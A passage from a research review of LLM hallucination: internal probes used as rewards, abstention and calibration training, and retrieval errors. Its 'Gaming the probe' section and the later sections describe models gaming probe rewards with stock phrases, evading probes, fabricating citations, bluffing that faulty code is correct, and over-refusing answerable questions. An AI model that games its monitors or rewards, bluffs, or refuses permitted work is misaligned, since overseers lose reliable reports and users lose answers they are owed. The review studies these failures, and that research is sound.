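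Like other probe-based methods, this one does not depend on any account of how hallucinations arise. Its success does raise the question of why a model would write a claim that its own activations mark as doubtful. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the work on the company's website, suggests three possible reasons:

- The model may be unsure that the task calls for facts, since people also ask it to write fiction.
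- Post-training may reward fluent, confident answers because checking facts is expensive.
- The parts of the network that check facts may have only a weak connection to the output.

The third reason resembles the weak late correction that Nguyen and colleagues proposed. The training results do not favour one explanation over the others. The premise that these probes detect Gemma's own uncertainty may also be partly wrong. They may be responding to features of the text, since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on text from other models.

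### Gaming the probe

A model trained with a probe's score as the reward may learn to raise the score without making its answers more accurate, for example by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects falsehoods. Prasad and colleagues prevent this by running the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's activations cannot affect the reward. The model could still learn to write text in which the probes miss falsehoods, but it receives only one score per response, which gives it little information about how to do so.

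The results suggest that this worked for 360 steps. Gemini's judgements confirmed that responses had improved, and the grading probes chose responses equally well using the original or the trained model's activations. The monitor also remained useful, finding 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's when the system did not insert passages.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said that when the team pushed the training too far, Gemma became incoherent before they saw any gaming of the probe, so they stopped. McGrath advised against using the method on the most advanced models for now, and Goodfire's Dan Balsam acknowledged that other set-ups do lead models to evade probes.

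*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) is the closest to a repetition, but it aimed to reduce harmful answers rather than false ones. It trained a Llama and a Mistral model with rewards from a frozen copy. Llama's activations stayed close to the original, and probes could still monitor it about as well as before. Monitoring degraded more in Mistral's last layers. With extended training, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well because they were harmless. Freezing the copy protected the probe's signal but did not keep the answers useful. The equivalent failure for hallucination would be a model that retracts almost everything, and Gemma's tendency to abandon every flagged claim is a mild form of it.

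A Stanford course project produced a much worse failure. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on an arithmetic game. The player must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, so a program can check every answer exactly. A linear probe read at the end of the model's reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.98. Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the only reward for 100 steps, starting from two versions of the model:

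| Starting model | Average probe score | Accuracy of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained with the exact checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 55% → 24% |
| Trained only on worked examples | 0.47 → 0.99 | 29% → 7% |

By the end of training, the probe assigned the answers a probability of being correct close to 1, although most were wrong. Before this training, correct solutions had tended to contain phrases such as "let me" and "step by step", and the probe had apparently learned to associate that style with success. The second model came to use several such phrases in every response, whether or not the arithmetic was correct. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

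Using the same probe to pick the highest-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. The probe was also safe to use in the reward when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied its score by the exact checker's, because a wrong answer could then receive at most a tenth of the full reward.

The scoring copy may explain part of the difference from Goodfire's result. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded it every round from the latest version of the model in training, so changes in that model's activations could affect later rewards, whereas Goodfire kept its copy fixed. But the stock phrases were in the text, so they might well have earned high scores from a fixed copy too. Goodfire also used a model more than 20 times as large, penalised departures from the original model more heavily and added checks for vague or unreadable responses. Its grading probes were trained on hundreds of thousands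 of failed corrections, many of them presumably fluent, which may have made the probes less likely to give high scores for style alone. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered most.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a related failure in robot control. Its system could select actions that scored much higher on sparse autoencoder features, but the robots did not succeed more often.

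Exact checks are rarely possible for factual writing, but occasional web searches could play a similar role. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive checker when the probe's score is uncertain. The Stanford result is a reason to check some confident scores too, because that probe gave its most confident scores after it had become unreliable.

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) objects more broadly that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades it. If that happened to a hallucination probe, developers would lose a way of detecting errors as well as a source of rewards. *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) defends the research but expects some versions to be riskier than others. If a fixed probe fails, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards. Retraining the probe every 100 steps or so during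 training could teach the model to avoid any representation that a probe can read. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites some support for using a fixed probe. Probes made before training were found to remain largely reliable when their scores serve as rewards, provided that training does not backpropagate through the probe.

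## Training models to abstain and to state calibrated confidence

Developers with an answer key can reward a model based on its answers alone, without a probe, and choose how an abstention scores compared with a mistake. According to the incentive account of hallucination, models have learned to guess because developers and testers have mostly scored "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. Training experiments support much of this account, because changing the score for abstentions greatly changes how often a model abstains.

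### Why guessing pays

The account comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a version in April 2026 under the title "Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations".

The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that

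error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

The misclassification rate is how often someone would be wrong if they used the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a standard estimate of how much the data leaves out, so if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

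This helps explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing plain text, gave Michael Batkin's sport as "Pickleball". But it doesn't explain why models keep guessing after post-training, when they could learn to abstain. The second part of the argument addresses this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model's answer has probability *p* of being right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *k* points and an abstention scores 0. The expected score for answering is

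*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If wrong answers cost nothing, *k* is 0 and guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The AA-Omniscience index, by contrast, applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and no penalty for abstaining.

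Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks developers already use and stating the penalty in each question's instructions. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be, and the model that scores best under one penalty may not score best under another. Stating the penalty also lets testers check whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises. Georgia Tech's article about the research, *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, calls this proposal "open rubrics".

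The calculation shows how to get the best score on a test, not how training changes a model. A developer may not train on anything resembling the benchmark, and a model that would score higher by abstaining may misjudge its chance of being right. Experiments are needed to show how much the scoring matters in practice.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

An early approach trained models on examples of admitting uncertainty. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each question in a training set once. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where its own answer had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. At test time, the model answers and then states whether it is sure.

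After being trained to abstain, LLaMA 7B declined 95–99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, compared with 18–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also used average precision to test whether the model's most confident answers were correct. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 single-task comparisons, though six of the gains were smaller than one point. The largest gains were in the 13-billion-parameter model.

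Later work found that this kind of training can cause many false abstentions. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes some of them to conflicting labels. A model may represent two questions similarly, such as who directed each of two minor films, but be able to answer only one. If it is trained to answer that one and to say "I don't know" to the other, it may learn to decline both.

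### Rewarding right answers, abstentions and mistakes differently

*TruthRL* uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response receives an "advantage".

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

where *r* is its own reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

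Suppose two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions, which score 0, beat the average and become more common. With four right and two wrong, the average is +0.25 and abstentions become less common. Abstentions become more common whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

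For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with a two-way reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They also tested a version of R-Tuning that taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions for which none of 256 sampled answers was right. All training used the CRAG question set. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

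| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

The last two rows are the best evidence here for the incentive account. They differ only in the reward for abstaining, and that difference raised the abstention rate from zero to almost half.

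R-Tuning made this model attempt fewer questions, but it got the same share of its attempts wrong as the original model, as if it had withheld answers at random. The model trained with the three-way reward did better, getting 31% of questions right and 20.5% wrong. If the original model had withheld answers at random until it attempted the same number of questions, it would have got 19% right and 32% wrong. Random withholding would therefore account for about two thirds of the fall in wrong answers, but it would also have lost many more right answers.

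In Qwen2.5 7B, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 61% to 13% and right answers from 23% to 19%. The model abstained on 69% of the questions, up from 16%. R-Tuning also made the model's attempted answers more reliable, but cut its right answers to 10%.

None of these figures directly measures false abstentions. Llama lost few right answers, which suggests that it abstained on few questions the original model got right. But the two-way reward produced more right answers in both models (37% in Llama and 29% in Qwen), so the models probably abstained on some questions they could have learned to answer, or guess correctly.

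The methods also carried over differently to grade-school mathematics. With the three-way reward, Llama's accuracy on these problems rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and the model abstained on 2.7%. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right. This may be because training on fixed "I don't know" labels leads a model to produce a phrase on questions it found hard before training, while reinforcement learning keeps comparing abstentions with the model's current answers. In support of this, rewarding abstention on questions the model couldn't answer before training did not improve the three-way reward's overall results.

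The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns *a*, answering pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*) / 2

These are the results for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
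| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The behaviour changes in the direction the calculation predicts. The researchers conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. A hospital that considers mistakes much worse than abstaining might reasonably prefer the last row.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An abstention gives the user no information about how likely the model was to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model answer every question and state a confidence between 0 and 1. Their reward is

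*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81, whereas a wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

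*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the answer's true chance of being right. The average reward is then *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance. For example, with an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

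Some scoring rules for confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated its confidence accurately. A wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training could teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty. The table compares their reward with an ordinary reward for right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. The AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

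| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions like those in training** | | | |
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Six other question sets** | | | |
| Original model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

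After ordinary training, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% in both settings, and the AUROC is 0.50, so the model's stated confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every answer. Training with the Brier score corrected most of this overconfidence on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than instructions to think about uncertainty. Giving the ordinarily trained model these instructions only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 without them.

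This method does not reduce the number of wrong answers by itself, since 38% of the trained model's answers to familiar questions were still wrong. Something has to act on the stated confidence, as with a probe's score. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, an application could withhold every answer with confidence below 75%, which would be the best threshold if calibration were perfect. But on new kinds of question the calibration error was 0.21, so the stated figures could be badly off. Withholding answers would also add false abstentions, which this study did not count. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar questions, the model could express high confidence in several incompatible answers.

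### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to abstention

Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, often train them with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right. According to the incentive account, this should make models less likely to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that four models, each tested on three sets of unanswerable questions, abstained less often after this kind of training. For example, Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% afterwards.

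*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, while others contained a false premise or lacked necessary information. One asked how much medicine to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by asking for the missing detail.

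Abstention results ranged from near-perfect on one set of famous unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, including on mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training usually emphasises. Longer reasoning generally improved their accuracy but made abstention worse.

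That comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it may seem. Developers made both reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, by fine-tuning on worked reasoning from other models. The two models may have learned from those examples that every problem has an answer. Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checked answers, made the model abstain less often on questions where it should have abstained.

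*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about current products. It also used an automatic judge to identify abstentions, and the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which makes small differences less precise. But the broad result agrees with the *TruthRL* experiment, where the two-way reward almost eliminated abstentions.

A well-written system prompt made the models tested in *AbstentionBench* abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. Their own examples suggest that this inability is not the whole explanation, because the reasoning models' working often included expressions of doubt but ended in a definite answer.

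### Do models invent citations to please a grader?

Models may invent references because a human or automatic grader might prefer an answer with sources and not check that they exist. Naboulsi tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on an imperfect measure while doing worse at what it was supposed to measure. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model.

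The study used 900 questions about law, medicine and other scientific research. A third called for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for sources that do not exist. The main analysis covered 12 open-weight models at different stages of post-training.

Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% afterwards. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone cannot explain the result.

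However, the prediction that best distinguished incentives from ignorance as explanations for fabrication failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to raise fabrication most where the incentive to fake a citation was strongest, but found no such pattern in the first 12 models. With three more models included, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The study had a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect with 12 models and 83% with all 15, so it could have missed a real effect.

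Another, simpler explanation for the main result is that base models may fabricate less partly because they write fewer citations. Post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply citations when a user asks for them, whether or not they know any. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are possibly reward hacking, but that this is unproven and proving it would require changing the reward during training.

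In a related test, a simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A careless grader could therefore reward fabrication, but the test doesn't show that the developers of these models used one.

### When a reward teaches a model to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race*, another November study, did change the reward during training. It examined tasks in which a program can check one kind of answer but not the other. For example, a model may say that a piece of code has a bug and give an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm. If it says that the code is correct, no test can prove it right. Suppose that calling the code correct always earns *b*, while reporting a bug earns *r* if the example works and nothing otherwise. If the model's examples work with probability *p*,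 reporting a bug pays better on faulty code when

*pr* > *b*

Otherwise the model earns more by bluffing, which here means calling faulty code correct.

The researchers trained small models in seven settings involving logic puzzles, code and mathematics. No run that started with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. When the ratio started slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model's skill improved quickly enough. In one logic setting with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first became less honest and then recovered to 68–85% honest answers. In a control, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving brought no benefit. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing.

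In the mathematics setting, the unchecked response was "I don't know", so the failure was false abstention. The model's answers were right about 70% of the time before training. By the same calculation, if the reward for abstaining is more than about 70% of the reward for a right answer, training could push the model towards abstaining on problems it can solve.

Too large a reward for the other response also causes problems. When reporting a bug had three times the expected reward of calling the code correct, two code models called about half of all correct programs faulty. This happened because training on one question also affects the model's responses to others. A reward may therefore set the right threshold for each question and still teach the model to answer or abstain too often overall.

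### Incentives and internal mechanisms

The incentive account is mostly compatible with the internal ones, because it offers a reason why training would produce the mechanisms that circuit studies describe. Nguyen and colleagues take this view, citing rewards for guessing as a pressure towards hallucination before asking how the network ends up answering. If training never rewards abstaining, it does not push the model to strengthen an internal signal for it. A late correction that is often too weak is roughly what one would expect from such training. The contrast Kazei found between Llama and Qwen also fits this account, since Llama's developers had specifically trained it to decline some questions.

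Some evidence suggests that training can change whether a model acts on its internal information while leaving that information intact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain. In one logic setting in *Honesty Is a Race*, a probe trained beforehand could still read the truth after the model had learned to bluff. In such cases, a better reward might reduce errors without teaching the model any new facts.

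But incentives do not explain which questions a model gets wrong. Haiku may have made its false claim about Karpathy's paper because the network misjudged its own knowledge, and even a model trained only to maximise its score would still answer if it overestimated its knowledge. The *TruthRL* results show signs of this problem. On one set of multi-step questions, about two thirds of the trained Llama's attempts were wrong, so it would have scored better by abstaining on all of them. These questions were not from the training set, and the model may not have detected how much harder they were.

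To test directly how the accounts fit together, researchers could train copies of one model with the two-way and three-way rewards, then look for the commit-abstain components and familiarity features in each. If the three-way reward mainly strengthened the late push towards abstaining, the circuit account would describe how the incentive takes effect. If the model abstained more but these components had not changed, the increase would have to come from something else in the network.

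## Retrieval and errors made with the source in view

Rewarding a model for abstaining can stop it from guessing, but can't teach it a fact it never learned. Retrieval can supply the missing fact, but the model then has to find it in the retrieved text, which creates new ways to fail. The model may ignore the document, misread it or mix it with what it learned in training. The document may also be irrelevant, or it may be false, in which case a model that follows it faithfully will still give a wrong answer.

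### The same models with and without search

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Each model took the test once from memory and once with a Wikipedia search tool.

| | Right answers to answerable questions | Abstentions on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 55.5% | 54.7% |
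| With search | 68.8% | 47.7% |

Search helped every model on the answerable questions, but the drop in abstention was much less even. Abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5% for one small model, Hermes3 3B, while the average for the other eight, calculated from the published scores, fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

Many of the failures to abstain were also fairly harmless. The largest group of unanswerable questions was ambiguous ones, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. The models abstained on only 28% of these without search and 22% with it. Answering "Tbilisi" counts as a failure here, though few people would call it a hallucination.

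Models with web search now make few errors on simple facts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with web search had already reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, and that about 3% of that benchmark's answers may be wrong. They therefore wrote 950 harder opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the sources and read them.

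Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. Some of the 60% may therefore be true statements with bad references, and part of the improvement may come from search supplying real ones. The remaining errors with search were often about content. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions were chosen because their answers should not change. Such errors are hard to catch because the reference is real. They are also hard to score, and the judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content.

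### When added text discourages abstention

Other studies have found larger drops in abstention. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding retrieved text lowered the share of questions on which models abstained from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of this is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. The researchers had a language model judge whether each text held enough information to answer the question. When it didn't, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. But they also answered correctly 35–62% of the time, by using what they remembered or guessing well, so abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many right answers.

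Models seem less likely to abstain when the text they are given looks like an answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters by changing the passages and keeping the questions the same. In one condition, all five passages were on a related topic but lacked the answer. In the other, one passage contained a planted error, such as "Anne Archer" in place of the singer Tami Lynn. The models were told to abstain if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

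Setiawan counts all the answers to misleading passages as hallucinations, which is debatable. The instructions told the models to use only the passages, and without any passages they could answer only 12% of these questions correctly. A model that repeats a planted name has followed its instructions and usually could not have given the correct name on its own. The result does show that telling a model to abstain when information is missing gives little protection against false information.

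In Xie and colleagues' study, too, abstention depended on the content of the retrieved documents. Given unanswerable questions, the models abstained 16–20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer, and 89–99% of the time when every document indicated that the question had no answer. The questions in the two groups differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Documents indicating that a question had no answer were also rare.

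*MisleadQA* (2026) reports right answers, misled answers and abstentions separately for six models on multiple-choice questions. It compares an ordinary prompt with a strict one, which tells the models to rely on the passage instead of outside knowledge and to abstain if the passage doesn't settle the question.

| Passage | Prompt | Right | Misled | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | Ordinary | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
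| Supports the right answer | Strict | 91.3% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Suggests a wrong answer without establishing it | Ordinary | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| Suggests a wrong answer without establishing it | Strict | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% |
| States a wrong answer | Ordinary | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |

With the suggestive passages, the strict prompt halved the number of misled answers but also eliminated most of the correct ones. Among the answers the models still gave, the share that was wrong rose from 35% to 68%. Forbidding a model to use its memory removes a source of hallucinations when the passage is good, but it also prevents the model from using what it remembers to resist a bad passage.

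Some ordinary methods make better use of both sources. In Xie and colleagues' study, telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50% to 60% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by only 1.5 points. The increase more than offset the decline that search had caused in these models. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's stated confidence and a second model's judgement of whether the text was sufficient. For the same share of questions attempted, this often gave more accurate answers than using confidence alone. For Gemma 2 27B, the largest gain on the HotpotQA question set exceeded 10%, but Musique showed no gain.

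Setiawan had each model answer a second time from memory and abstain if the two answers conflicted. The share of questions answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3% when the passage was misleading, and from 79.3% to 33.4% when it was correct. Withholding answers at random, at the rate seen with correct passages, would have lowered the first figure to 17.5%, so most of the apparent protection came from answering less. A better version used a separate classifier to test whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. It answered 14.0% of questions with misleading passages and 54.7% of those with correct ones. Random withholding that left 54.7% of the questions with correct passages answered would have left 28.7% of those with misleading passages answered.

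### Copying heads and remembered facts

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied the internal cause of errors that models make with an accurate document in the prompt. They build on the usual account of recall, in which attention heads move information and MLP layers (which they call feed-forward networks, or FFNs) store it. Some heads tend to copy the tokens they attend to. Sun and colleagues propose that a model hallucinates when the information these heads pick up from the document has too little influence on the output and certain late MLP layers add too much from memory.

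They measured each side with a score, computed for every token of the response:

document score of a head = cos(*e*, *x*)

memory score of an MLP layer = JSD(*q* before the layer, *q* after the layer)

For the document score, *x* is the token's vector in the last layer, and *e* is the average last-layer vector of the 10% of document tokens the head attends to most. The score is high if the model is writing something similar in meaning to the text the head attends to. For the memory score, *q* is the set of word probabilities the logit lens gives. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

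The researchers applied these scores to Llama 2 7B responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every claim that the supplied documents did not support. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher document scores on faithful responses than on hallucinated ones. The heads whose scores best predicted hallucination tended to be copying heads, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. Memory scores in the late layers were higher on hallucinated responses.

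When the model hallucinated, the heads attended to the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. In most cases, the model seems to have read the right passage but lost the information later.

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues disrupted the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five late MLP layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes to neighbouring heads or layers did. These components therefore matter for writing faithful text. But a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, and making faithful responses less probable doesn't show that natural hallucinations arise the same way.

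The scores are also less specific than their names suggest. An MLP layer can change the predicted word by adding a remembered fact, but also by adjusting grammar or style. The researchers found that memory scores were lower on faithful responses for which the model already knew the answer than on hallucinated ones, which complicates the idea that memory overrides the document. High memory scores may reflect guesses more than stored facts. The document score will be low whenever a response departs from the passage, whatever the reason.

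### How well the two scores detect hallucinations

The detector, also called ReDeEP, subtracts one side from the other:

*H* = *α* × (sum of memory scores) − *β* × (sum of document scores)

A high *H* suggests a hallucination. The researchers chose *α*, *β* and the number of heads and layers separately for each model and dataset. These are the AUROCs on RAGTruth for the version that scores every token:

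| | Best earlier detector | Memory scores only | Document scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.729 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.809 | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

Combining the scores beat the best earlier detector by 0.004 to 0.043 AUROC. Most of the signal came from the document scores, and adding the memory scores raised AUROC by at most 0.02. A second version, which compares larger chunks of text, gained more from the combination (up to 0.10) and reached 0.824 on Llama 2 13B. But it uses a separate text-comparison model to measure how similar a response is to the document, so the attention heads determine only which chunks are compared.

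The best settings do not point to a compact circuit either. For Llama 3 8B, the token version used 3 heads and 30 of the model's 32 MLP layers. If a few late layers injected remembered facts, one would expect it to use far fewer MLP layers.

Sun and colleagues also tried to prevent hallucinations with a method called AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"). Whenever *H* for a token exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the chosen MLP layers. On RAGTruth, it multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 and the layers' outputs by 0.2. When GPT-4o compared the resulting responses with the original model's, it more often judged the AARF responses more truthful. The researchers say the method reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent".

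This is weak evidence of greater faithfulness. A preference between two responses does not show how many unsupported claims either contains, or whether the adjusted model left out useful information. The instructions to GPT-4o also labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", so the judge could tell them apart. A stronger test would hide the labels and count unsupported claims. It would also compare AARF with the same adjustment applied to random heads and layers, and with a plain instruction to follow the document.

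### Grounding Probes: reading the answer with a second model

ReDeEP needs access to the activations of the model that wrote the response, which rules out most commercial models. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this by having a second model, the observer, read the document, question and finished response without generating any text. The researchers average the observer's middle-layer vectors over the response tokens, reduce the average to 512 dimensions, and train a logistic regression to predict whether the response contains anything the document doesn't support.

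They trained the probe on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses and tested it on 2,700 others, written by six models from 2023. Their comparison was LettuceDetect, an existing detector that marks unsupported words and learned from the same dataset. The table shows AUROCs with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer:

| | All responses together | Average over the six writing models |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect alone | 0.864 | 0.826 |
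| Probe alone | 0.894 | 0.857 |
| Both scores averaged | 0.924 | 0.896 |

The second column is the fairer measure. The share of responses containing a hallucination ranged from 9% to 56% across the models that wrote them, so a detector tested on all the responses together gets some credit just for identifying which models hallucinate more often.

Adding the internal signal to the text detector raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.07. Some of this gain may come from the observer's size, since it has about 35 times as many parameters as LettuceDetect. With a 3-billion-parameter observer, the probe alone scored 0.879 on all responses, only 0.015 above the text detector. Training the observer itself to classify responses would show how much reading its hidden states adds. Asking the observers whether a response was unsupported worked much worse than probing them, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, though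 the researchers tried only one wording.

The probe scored 0.916 on responses by Llama 2 13B, well above ReDeEP's 0.82, although it had far more labelled examples to learn from. It probably detects the observer's own comparison of the response with the document. The observer did not write the response, so its activations contain no record of how much the writing model relied on the document or on its memory. The probe's success is therefore not evidence for the copying-head account.

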